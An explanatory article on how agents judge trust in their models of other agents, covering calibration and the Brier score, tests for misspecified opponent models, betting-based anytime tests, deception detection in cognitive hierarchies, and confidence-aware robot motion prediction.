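# Calibrating confidence in opponent models

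## Opponent models and what calibration means

An agent that acts among other agents has to anticipate them. A poker player estimates how often a rival bluffs, and a self-driving car estimates whether the driver in the next lane will give way. An *opponent model* is a rule that takes the history of interaction and gives the probabilities of another agent's next actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, explains that the word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar games. Researchers still use it for any other agent, including partners.

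Opponent models are often wrong, so an agent that uses one must also judge how far to trust it. Too much trust leads to losses when the other agent does something unexpected, and too little means missing gains that a decent model would have brought. Such mistakes also matter among agents that are supposed to cooperate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour among six main ways groups of language-model agents fail.

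### Matching pennies

The simplest setting for the problem is a children's game. Two players each secretly turn a coin to Heads or Tails, then show their coins at the same moment. One player, the matcher, gains 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Her opponent's payoffs are the reverse. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses the same payoffs, under the name hide-and-seek, to test how language models handle opponents over 50-round matches.

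No fixed choice is safe in this game, because the other player has a winning reply to it. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, has both players choose Heads and Tails with equal probability. Each then expects to earn zero, which is the *value* of the game. A matcher who plays the equilibrium needs no opponent model, but her expected earnings stay at zero even when her opponent favors Heads or Tails.

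To profit from a habit, she needs a *forecast*, the probabilities her model gives for one particular next action. Let q be the forecast probability of Heads. If she plays Heads, she wins with probability q and loses with probability 1 − q, so she expects 2q − 1. If she plays Tails, she expects 1 − 2q. Her *best response*, the strategy that earns most against a given forecast or opponent strategy, is therefore Heads when q is above one half, Tails when q is below one half, and either when q is exactly one half. Against an opponent who really plays Heads 70% of the time, she earns an average of 0.40 a round by always playing Heads.

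Doing so makes her predictable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the *exploitability* of a strategy as the amount that an adversary who best-responds to it wins beyond the value of the game. In matching pennies, a player who chooses Heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|, which is 0 for the equilibrium strategy and 1, the maximum, for always playing Heads. A forecast of 51% leads to the same best response as a forecast of 99%, so the exploitability is one unit per round in both cases, but the expected gain is 0.02 in the first and 0.98 in the second. *StratFormer* (2026), which develops a learned opponent model for a small poker game, notes more generally that a best response can become highly exploitable when the model behind it is incorrect.

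### Kinds of opponent model

The oldest kind of opponent model counts the opponent's past actions. In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each player treats the other's past action frequencies as the probabilities of the next action, so 35 Heads in 50 rounds give a 70% forecast of Heads. A single frequency misses any habit that depends on what has just happened. Albrecht and Stone describe the usual remedy, which is to keep separate counts for different situations, such as one for rounds after the opponent played Heads and another for rounds after Tails. Choosing the situations is difficult. A matcher who conditions on both players' actions in the last three rounds has 64 situations to track, and a 50-round match is too short to observe each of them even once.

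When data are scarce, it can work better to start from a list of complete candidate models, called *types* in the literature, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. Suppose the matcher thinks that her opponent either alternates strictly between Heads and Tails or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility the same prior probability. She then sees Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails. An alternating opponent makes all five switches with certainty, and a fair coin produces them with probability 1/32. Her posterior probability for the alternating type is now 32/33, or about 97%, and her forecast of Heads for the next round is about 98%. With a large table of counts, she would need far more than six rounds to learn this. Albrecht and Stone note that this speed comes with a weakness, since the beliefs cover only the listed types and so cannot reveal that the list is wrong.

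A third way is to train a neural network on records of earlier play. The network can map a history directly to action probabilities or to a weighted mixture of known types. Nobody has to write the types down in advance, but training may need a lot of data, and little of that data supports the network's predictions for an opponent unlike those in the records.

Recursive models predict an opponent's move by modelling the opponent's own reasoning. The matcher might suppose that her opponent expects her to repeat her last Heads and will play Tails to avoid a match, so she plays Tails too. An opponent who foresees this plays Heads instead, and the reasoning can continue without end. Modellers stop it at some depth by assuming a simple player at the lowest level. Albrecht and Stone report that when the designers of one such model fitted it to a large body of human play, they estimated people's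 average depth at about 1.5. They also report experiments with artificial players in which depths beyond 2 brought no significant benefit.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A player's winnings are a poor measure of the quality of its opponent model. Xie and colleagues describe the use of a model as a chain in which the history leads to a forecast, the forecast to a best response, the response to an action, and the action to a payoff. A player can get a high payoff through a crude regularity or luck, so judging the model requires comparing its forecasts with what the opponent did.

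The best-known comparison is *calibration*. In the formulation of Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events that he forecasts at 30% turn out to happen in the long run. To state this for the matcher, suppose she writes down a forecast before each of t rounds. Collect the rounds in which her forecast of Heads was x, let n(x) be their number, and let h(x) be the share of them in which the opponent did play Heads. She is calibrated if h(x) is close to x for every x that she uses often. The average squared gap measures how far she falls short:

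calibration error = Σ (n(x)/t) · (h(x) − x)²

where the sum runs over all the forecasts she used. With finely varying forecasts, analysts usually put neighbouring values into one group, since otherwise most groups would hold a single round.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (c − a)² over all forecasts, where c is the forecast probability of Heads and a is 1 if Heads came up and 0 if not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst score. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 no matter what happens.

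The Brier score contains the calibration error as one of its parts. Within the group of rounds that share a forecast x, the average squared distance between x and the outcomes equals the variance of the outcomes, h(x)(1 − h(x)), plus the squared gap (h(x) − x)². Averaging the gaps over all groups gives the calibration error. Averaging the variances gives what Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call the refinement score, and this can be taken apart once more. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out, it equals the overall variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the group frequencies h(x) around the overall frequency. That last quantity is the *resolution*: the degree to which the forecasts separate the occasions on which an event happens from those on which it does not. The result is

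Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where *uncertainty* stands for the overall variance. It depends on the opponent's behaviour alone. The forecaster can improve her score only by reducing the calibration error or raising the resolution.

Now take an opponent who strictly alternates, with Heads on odd rounds and Tails on even ones. Foster and Hart work through the same case as a climate in which it rains every other day. Heads comes up half the time, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Here are four ways of forecasting him, with the matcher's earnings if she best-responds each time and tosses a coin when indifferent:

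| Forecast of Heads on odd / even rounds | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | +1 |
| 0% / 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. The forecast that follows the pattern is also calibrated, but it wins every round because it has higher resolution. The cautious forecast of 75% and 25% is badly calibrated, since Heads always comes up after a forecast of 75% and never after one of 25%. It still earns as much as the perfect forecast, because only the side of 50% matters in this game. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is wrong every time, as in the last row, has the highest possible resolution. Someone who knew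 to reverse those forecasts could predict the opponent perfectly.

Calibration still matters to a decision-maker who best-responds to forecasts, as Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating*. Her *regret* is the extra amount she would have earned if, in each group of rounds with the same forecast, she had played the best single action for that group in hindsight. Every decision problem induces its own scoring rule, and her regret is exactly the calibration error under that rule. The matcher's regret is 2 per round with the reversed forecast and zero in the other three rows. Foster and Hart also prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in every decision problem with bounded payoffs simultaneously. The cautious forecast does not meet this broader condition. If its user is offered a side bet that costs 0.80 and pays 1 on Heads, she will refuse it on odd rounds, when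 it would earn her a certain profit of 0.20. A calibrated forecaster can therefore act on her own probabilities without regret whatever the stakes, but she needs resolution to profit from them.

Calibration is also weak evidence that a forecaster understands the opponent. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomised procedures can achieve it without any knowledge of the process they forecast. Dawid's paper contains a stricter test, which compares the average forecast with the actual frequency in a chosen subset of rounds, rather than in all rounds with the same forecast. Any rule can choose the subset if it uses only information available before each round. For the alternating opponent, the rule could choose the rounds that follow a Heads. The constant forecast is 50% in all of these rounds, but Heads never comes up.

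### Three things that "confidence" can mean

"I'm confident in my model of him" is an ambiguous statement, and it differs from a forecast such as "I'm 90% confident he'll play Heads." *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) adopts distinctions from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci that fit this problem well.

*Risk* is the uncertainty that remains within one fully specified model, such as whether a fair coin will land Heads. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty over which model in a given set is right, assuming one of them is. A matcher who is evenly split between "he always plays Heads" and "he always plays Tails" gives Heads a 50% chance, just as she would for a fair coin, but after one round she will be certain which model is right. *Misspecification* is the possibility that no model in the set is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*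 (2020) builds a theory of choice around this possibility and notes that earlier work identifies it as the most challenging of the three. *Model confidence*, an agent's estimate of how reliable its opponent model is, has to account for both ambiguity and misspecification, because the probabilities inside the model don't express either on their own.

An example adapted from Dawid shows how much these can differ. A matcher assumes that her opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, and she begins with every bias equally likely. Her forecast of Heads after r Heads in n rounds is then (r + 1)/(n + 2). The opponent actually alternates between Heads and Tails. After 1,000 rounds and 500 Heads, her forecast is 50%, so she has no confidence about the next action. But her posterior puts 95% probability on the bias being within about three percentage points of one half, so she has little doubt about which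 coin he is tossing, even though he is not tossing one. Even the best coin in her set would produce that exact sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2^1000. Her posterior does not reflect this poor fit because it compares the candidates only with one another. Detecting the failure takes a statistical test of the whole set.

After every odd round, the opponent has played Heads one more time than Tails, so her forecast of Heads is slightly above 50%. She plays Heads next, and the opponent plays Tails. After every even round, she is indifferent and tosses a coin. She loses half a unit per round on average for as long as she plays this way, even though her forecasts look well calibrated when similar values are grouped together. She loses because she acts on tiny differences in her forecasts that she had no good reason to trust. If she had rounded her forecasts to the nearest whole per cent,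 she would soon have been indifferent in every round, and tossing a coin each time would have let her break even on average.

### Limited evidence and reactive opponents

So far the opponent, like the weather, has not reacted to the matcher. Once he does react, two difficulties make an opponent model harder to trust than a weather forecast with the same record.

One problem is that the agent's own play limits the evidence. This is true even in matching pennies, where both coins are on the table after every round, because an opponent model covers every possible history and the matcher sees only the histories she helps to create. Suppose her opponent alternates until she plays Tails three times in a row, then switches to something else. A matcher who follows the alternation never plays Tails three times in a row. To learn what would happen, she must play Tails in a round when her model predicts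 Heads, which costs her 2 units if the model is right. The problem is worse in poker, since a player who folds usually does not see the other hand.

Beliefs can therefore stay wrong indefinitely without anything contradicting them. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named and defined this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but may be false about situations that never come up. Better feedback helps. Formenti proves that when players worry that their models are misspecified, more informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that false beliefs can sustain.

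The other difficulty is that the opponent may respond to being modelled. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed he would not, mostly to keep the problem manageable. The alternating opponent loses a unit every round to a matcher who has found his pattern, so he has a strong reason to drop it. Once he notices that she plays Heads on odd rounds and Tails on even ones, he can do the reverse and win every round until she changes her forecast. Her calibration record is perfect until he switches, but it covers only rounds from before he noticed her pattern.

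## Testing whether an opponent model is wrong

### Relative fit and correctness

Bayesian updating can make an agent nearly certain of a false model, as it did for the matcher who mistook an alternating opponent for a coin-tosser. Suppose she now considers two types of opponent, one who plays Heads 90% of the time and one who plays Heads 60%, and thinks them equally likely. Her real opponent alternates, so after 20 rounds she has seen 10 Heads and 10 Tails. The 90% type produces this sequence with probability 0.9^10 × 0.1^10, and the 60% type with probability 0.6^10 × 0.4^10. The second number is (0.24/0.09)^10 times the first, so the odds are now about 18,000 to 1 for the 60% type. Her posterior probability for it is above 99.99%, even though her opponent is neither type.

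*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) treats whether the listed opponent types are true as a separate question from which of them fits best. Payoffs may not reveal that a model is wrong. Albrecht's 2016 talk *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* described a robot playing rock-paper-scissors against a person who cycles through the three moves in a fixed order. The robot treats these moves as draws from one distribution and comes to estimate a probability of one third for each. Its model predicts that it will break even, and it does, although it would win every round with the right model.

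The matcher needs to know whether her data resemble what the model typically generates. She can't judge this from the likelihood alone, because any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million under a fair coin, even when the coin really is fair. The answer also depends on which feature of the data she checks. Under the 60% model, 10 or fewer Heads in 20 rounds has a 24% chance, so the count is unremarkable, but strict alternation over the same 20 rounds has a chance of about one in 800,000.

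### Comparing real actions with simulated ones

In 2015, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turned this kind of comparison into an algorithm that an agent can run while it plays. The *null hypothesis*, meaning the claim under test, is that the opponent's actions really come from the agent's model. Many standard tests assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which an opponent who reacts to events does not supply. The algorithm instead uses the model to simulate its own comparison data. After each round, it takes these steps:

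1. It adds the opponent's latest action to the record of his play.
2. It applies the model to the real history and draws an action from the resulting forecast. This action extends a simulated reference sequence. It repeats the draw for N further sequences, with N = 50 in the main experiments.
3. It scores each sequence by how well the actions agree with the forecasts. The test statistic is the difference between a sequence's score and the reference sequence's score, averaged over all rounds so far.
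4. It fits a curve to the statistics of the N simulated sequences, which shows how much the statistic varies when the model is right. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the statistic is often lopsided early on.
5. It compares the statistic of the real actions with this curve to obtain a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is right. It rejects the model if the p-value is below a chosen significance level.

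The algorithm approximates the p-value by dividing the height of the curve at the observed statistic by its height at the peak. On a normal curve, this ratio drops to 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, where the conventional p-value is about 0.002. A single check therefore rejects a correct model less often than its nominal level suggests.

The user has to supply the score functions, and the paper gives three. The first divides the forecast probability of the action the opponent chose by the probability of the most likely action, then averages over rounds. In the paper's example of five rounds with three possible actions, the first forecast is 30%, 10% and 60%, and the opponent chooses the second action, so that round scores 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The average over all five rounds is 0.47, whereas actions drawn from the model would average about 0.81. The second function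 compares the probability of the chosen action with the probabilities of actions the model would typically produce. The third measures the overlap between the opponent's overall action frequencies and the average forecast.

These scores can miss an obvious pattern. When the forecast is always 50%, the first two have the same value whatever the opponent does, and the third approaches its maximum for an alternating opponent just as it does for a fair coin. To detect the alternation, the matcher would have to add a score that depends on the order of the actions.

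Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the algorithm on players who followed random sequences of probability distributions and ignored each other's actions. They ran 1,000 processes of 10,000 steps each for games with 2, 10 and 20 actions, at a significance level of 0.01. Half the processes used a correct model and half a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the algorithm was correct in nearly 100% of the steps. The main exception was the third score alone, which performed very poorly on wrong models. It could not tell opponents apart because, over a long run, the average of many random distributions is close to uniform for every opponent.

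The second set of experiments used 78 small games and opponents who adapted to the other player, including decision trees and neural networks. The algorithm generally accepted correct models but rejected wrong ones only some of the time. A decision tree specifies how the opponent responds to each series of actions by the tester. If the tester never takes the actions that lead to some branch, a model that is wrong only on that branch makes the same forecasts as a correct one. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the tester act randomly, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because some networks differed in form but gave almost identical probabilities.

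No test can check behaviour that the tester never provokes, such as the earlier switch that only three Tails in a row would set off. Random play helps, but it is slow. A matcher that chooses by tossing a coin needs 14 rounds on average to produce three Tails in a row, and 2,046 to produce ten. Albrecht's talk listed when and how to explore as an open problem, along with how to revise a model after rejecting it. An agent with no better model can fall back on a safe strategy.

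### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary p-value is valid for one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. An agent would rather check after every round of a game and drop the model at the first rejection. Each check adds another chance of rejecting a correct model by fluke, and in an endless game a standard test repeated this way will eventually do so. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) likens the practice to p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. The accuracy figures from 2015 do not address this problem, since they count the steps at which the algorithm's verdict was right, not the correct models it rejected at least once.

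Tests based on betting remain valid however often the agent checks the results. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the opponent's actions at odds set by the model under test. If the model is right, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, so a large gain is evidence against the model. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an *e-value* as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth after any round is an e-value.

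A model gives Heads a 50% chance, and a bettor thinks the right figure is 70%. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after each Heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after each Tails. If the model is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the opponent plays 14 Heads in 20 rounds, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.4^14 × 0.6^6, or about 5. After 28 Heads in 40 rounds, the factor is about 27.

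To limit false alarms to 5%, the bettor rejects the model when her wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose the model is right and she stops as soon as she has 20. Because the bets are fair, her expected wealth is at most 1, so her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result is Ville's inequality (1939). It covers all rounds at once, so she can check her wealth after every round and stop whenever she likes.

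The multipliers are ratios of likelihoods, like those in Bayesian updating. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a unit bet against a single distribution is always a likelihood ratio between that distribution and some alternative. The 18,000 to 1 in the opening example is therefore a sound reason to reject the 90% model, but not to accept the 60% model, which needs its own test. A bettor who puts 90% on a switch in every round after the first would multiply her wealth by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 when the opponent goes from Heads to Tails, and by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 when he goes back. If he starts with Heads and switches every round, she has 25.6 times her starting wealth after the sixth round and can reject the 60% model too.

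She succeeds because she bets on the right pattern. Someone who bet on 70% Heads would lose steadily to the same opponent. A bettor who is unsure which pattern to expect can divide her starting wealth between several bets, because the total is still an e-value. If she put half on switches and half on 70% Heads, she would pass 20 in the eighth round instead of the sixth.

She can also learn what to bet on as she goes. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to cooperate by playing certain mixed strategies, see only one another's actions, and punish permanently once they have enough evidence that someone has deviated. The test bets on the frequencies observed so far. In matching pennies, this gives the same forecast, (r + 1)/(n + 2), as the earlier model of a coin with unknown bias. Learning takes time. After 28 Heads in 40 rounds, wealth against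 the 50% model is only 4.8, and it passes 20 after 42 Heads in 60 rounds.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that this test detects significant deviations in a finite expected time, provided that the deviating player uses the same probabilities in every round. The guarantee doesn't cover an alternating opponent, and the test would never catch him. Detection can also take longer if a player starts fairly and deviates later. If an opponent plays Heads in every round from the start, wealth passes 20 after 8 rounds. If he first plays fairly for 100 rounds, with 50 Heads, it takes another 38 rounds of constant Heads to reach 20. Capitaine and colleagues also offer a second method, which tests each block of rounds separately and ignores earlier blocks. It limits what any deviation can earn, because a player whose frequencies pass the check can gain little while the others keep to the agreed strategies.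 But each block adds a new risk of a false alarm, so the method doesn't limit false alarms over the whole game.

Gauthier and colleagues use betting to monitor whole groups of players. Their first test asks whether play is consistent with equilibrium, without requiring the monitor to know which equilibrium. In equilibrium, no player would earn more on average by replacing all their actions with one fixed alternative. For every player and every alternative, the monitor therefore bets that the alternative would have earned more. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the wealth in such a bet by

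1 − λX

where X is the player's actual payoff minus the payoff that the alternative would have brought, and λ is the size of the stake. Suppose that the matcher tosses a coin while her opponent plays Heads 70% of the time, and consider the bet that she should always play Heads, with λ = 0.2. Wealth rises by 20% when she plays Tails and he plays Heads, falls by 20% when both play Tails, and stays the same when she plays Heads. The rises outnumber the falls, so the evidence against equilibrium accumulates. There are four such bets in this game, which raises the rejection line from 20 to 80. Since the best stake depends on how profitable the deviation is, and the monitor does not know this, Gauthier and colleagues average over many values of λ.

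Their second test checks whether an agent follows a stated policy in a game whose situation changes from round to round. It compares the probability of each action under the policy with its probability under a suspected alternative. If the agent really follows the alternative, and the game has settled into its long-run pattern,

expected detection time ≤ (ln b + C)/D

where b is the rejection line, C is the largest possible change in log wealth in one round, and D is its average growth per round. For the bettor who rightly thinks that Heads comes up 70% of the time, ln b is about 3.0, C is about 0.51 and D is about 0.082, so she should expect to reject the 50% model within 43 rounds.

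In a simulated soccer game, Gauthier and colleagues mixed an attacker's equilibrium policy with a more timid one. Detection time rose with the inverse square of the timid policy's share, so halving that share made detection take about four times as long. The same pattern held in a predator-prey game in which the monitor was not given the size of the deviation and spread its bets over several possible sizes. Both tests need a lot of information. The first needs the payoffs of actions that nobody took, and the second needs the policy that the agent is supposed to follow. The analysis of detection times also assumes that the deviation does not change.

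Given enough data, a test can reject a model for an error that hardly matters. If an opponent plays Heads 50.5% of the time, even a matcher who knows this gains only 0.01 per round, yet a well-chosen bet against the 50% model would reach the rejection threshold after about 60,000 rounds. One remedy, used in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), is for players to reject a belief only when the evidence indicates that the opponents' strategy differs from it by more than a set tolerance.

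### When a model converges to the opponent's strategy

Rejecting a model does not supply a better one. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, asks when a modelling method will eventually learn the strategy of the easiest kind of opponent, one who never changes strategy. He calls a method *consistent* if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of rounds grows, whichever candidate strategies the method started from.

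Bayesian Best Response, which Ganzfried describes as the most successful earlier method, fails this requirement. It draws a small number of strategies from the prior before play begins, then models the opponent as a mixture of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time, and none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50%. No mixture of them can exceed 50% either, so the model will remain wrong however long play continues.

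The method can fail even when some mixture of the sampled strategies would be exactly right. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the sampled strategies are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their equal mixture is the true strategy, but Bayes' rule assumes that just one of them produced every move. Over a long match, the likelihood of each strategy depends on the product of its three probabilities, which is 0.032 for the first, 0.018 for the second and 0.030 for the third. The first fits slightly better than the third, and this advantage compounds until the first has practically all the posterior probability. The agent becomes almost certain that the opponent plays rock only 20% of the time.

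Ganzfried's method searches all possible opponent strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability. The search is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global. He proves that the method converges to the opponent's true strategy under two conditions. The agent must have a set of strategies whose combined results are compatible with only one opponent strategy, and it must keep using each of them in a share of the rounds that does not shrink to zero. An agent that always best-responds to its current model may violate the second condition. In poker, for instance, if the agent bets with a King and the opponent folds, it does not learn what the opponent would have done after a check.

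Ganzfried compared the methods in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one-dollar bets, against 100 randomly drawn opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, his method averaged 0.573 dollars per hand and Bayesian Best Response averaged 0.557, while a player who knew the opponent's strategy would have averaged 0.576. The best equilibrium strategy averaged 0.173. Inconsistency therefore reduced winnings only slightly in this small game, where the opponents came from the same prior as the ten sampled strategies. A larger game has far more possible strategies, so ten samples are less likely to include one close to the opponent's.

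### Noticing an opponent too sophisticated to model

An opponent who understands how an agent updates its beliefs can deliberately lead it to infer the wrong type. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with recursive models of limited depth. An agent can represent only opponents who reason less deeply than it does, so it never considers the correct explanation of a deeper opponent's behaviour.

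Their main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two are self-interested, opening with low offers and improving them after rejections, each up to its own limit. Rejecting bad offers therefore makes sense against the self-interested types, but it doesn't change the random type's offers, so the receiver should accept all of those.

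A deeper sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't correct the receiver's mistake, because every sequence of offers has the same probability under the random type. In the simulations, the receiver continued to accept, and the sender kept on average 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

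Alon and colleagues' remedy is the *ℵ-IPOMDP*. An IPOMDP (interactive partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard framework for agents who form beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the ℵ (aleph) marks an added test for opponents outside the model. The agent simulates what each type of opponent on its list would do, then checks whether the observed actions are typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, it compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the result with those for simulated sequences. Repetitive offers compress too well to look random. The agent also checks whether its total reward lies in the range that the type would normally produce.

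A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver abandons its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In a zero-sum game, it plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, which hurts the receiver too but penalizes the sender for deceiving it. The receiver can do all this without understanding how the deception works.

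The deeper sender in the simulations accounted for these checks and still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay enough to stay within the limits. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues also ran a zero-sum game in which a deeper player had been winning 2 units per round by seeing through its opponent's bluff. With the new mechanism, the opponent detected the anomaly and switched to its defensive strategy, and both players then earned zero.

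False alarms are the main weakness. When the sender really was random, strict settings often led the receiver to classify it as a deceiver and refuse its offers, losing money for no benefit. The risk is greater because the receiver runs the tests every round and never readmits a type that has failed. Looser settings reduce false alarms but give a real deceiver more room to deceive. Alon and colleagues tried a grid of 25 settings and found that the best one differed between the random sender and the two deceptive senders. Against one of the deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no mechanism. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded estimate of how well each type fits, so that the receiver would react less severely to an innocent anomaly.

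## Estimating confidence in a model during play

An agent can keep a numerical estimate of how well its model is working, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the model. It revises the estimate after every action and uses it to make forecasts sharper or vaguer. Roboticists developed the best-known version of this idea. A robot moving among people always needs some forecast, even when its model is failing.

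### The noisy-rational model

The method starts from a common model of human choice. Each available action a has a value Q(a), which measures how well it serves the person's supposed goal. The probability that the person chooses it is

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′ and β is zero or positive. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

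Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, because a low value describes someone who often fails to do what is best for them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of a person, and infers β from her behaviour with Bayes' rule. The robot's model determines which actions count as best for her, so she may look irrational only because the model does not capture what she wants.

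Suppose there are two actions with values 1 and 0, and β is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If β is 2, the person takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and the worse one with probability 12%. If β is 0, each has a probability of 50%. She now takes the worse action. The new probability that β is 2 is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.50) ≈ 19%

and the forecast of the better action, averaged over both values of β, drops from 69% to 57%. A second surprise would lower the probability of β = 2 to about 5%. Recovery is slower. After a single surprise, she must take the better action three times in a row to bring the probability back above 50%.

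The size of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the values, since doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model also doesn't allow a negative β, so an opponent who reliably takes the worse of two actions only moves the estimate towards 0 and the forecast towards 50%.

### Confidence-aware robots

Fisac and colleagues' main example is a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person is walking. Their model gives the highest value to steps that lead most directly to her goal. If the goal is far away, a one-metre step sideways adds about a metre to her trip. With β = 10, the sideways step is about 22,000 times less likely than a step straight ahead. With β = 0.05, it is only 5% less likely.

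The robot applies these probabilities step by step to forecast where the person could be at each future moment. The forecast is a narrow corridor towards her goal when β is high and spreads in every direction when β is low. The planner rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, so a wider forecast makes the robot leave more room. When the person has several possible destinations, the robot can infer β and her destination together.

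Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them alongside a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that inferred β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list. When people had to walk around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the robot that inferred β generally stayed further away from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. In the last setting, people visited two listed goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the list. The three robots kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds faster. People in a recording can't react to a robot, so these results are only weak evidence of how the robots would perform around people who do.

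If a robot car plans as though other drivers will not react to it, it may never find a gap large enough to merge. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) therefore models the human driver as a player in a game with the robot. A driver in the "follower" role adapts to the robot's plan, while one in the "leader" role expects the robot to adapt. The robot infers both the driver's role and β, so it also learns how much it can influence the driver.

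These estimates feed into a safety monitor, which takes control from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. A conventional monitor guards against everything the other car could physically do, including swerving into the robot. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores trajectories that the current beliefs make very improbable. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β is low for both, so almost no trajectory is improbable enough to ignore, and the monitor guards against the worst case as a conventional one does.

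They simulated 20 merges into a roundabout for each of three kinds of driver. Neither monitor allowed a collision, but they differed in how often they overrode the planner:

| Simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, never adjusts | 42.1 | 41.7 |

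Tian and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. Without β, the robot relied on its model of the distracted driver and crashed in 25% of the simulations. With β and a model in which drivers ignore the robot, it never crashed, but its confidence was always low. Even with a driver who followed the game model, its override rate was 24.7, no better than the worst-case monitor's. Tracking confidence protected the robot when its model was bad, but merging efficiently still required a good model.

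Many driving systems now use neural networks that output a forecast without assigning values to actions. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adapts β to networks that forecast a bell curve over the other driver's acceleration and steering. The method divides the curve's variance by β, which ranges from a chosen minimum to 1. At the paper's minimum of 0.03, the curve is almost six times as wide as the original.

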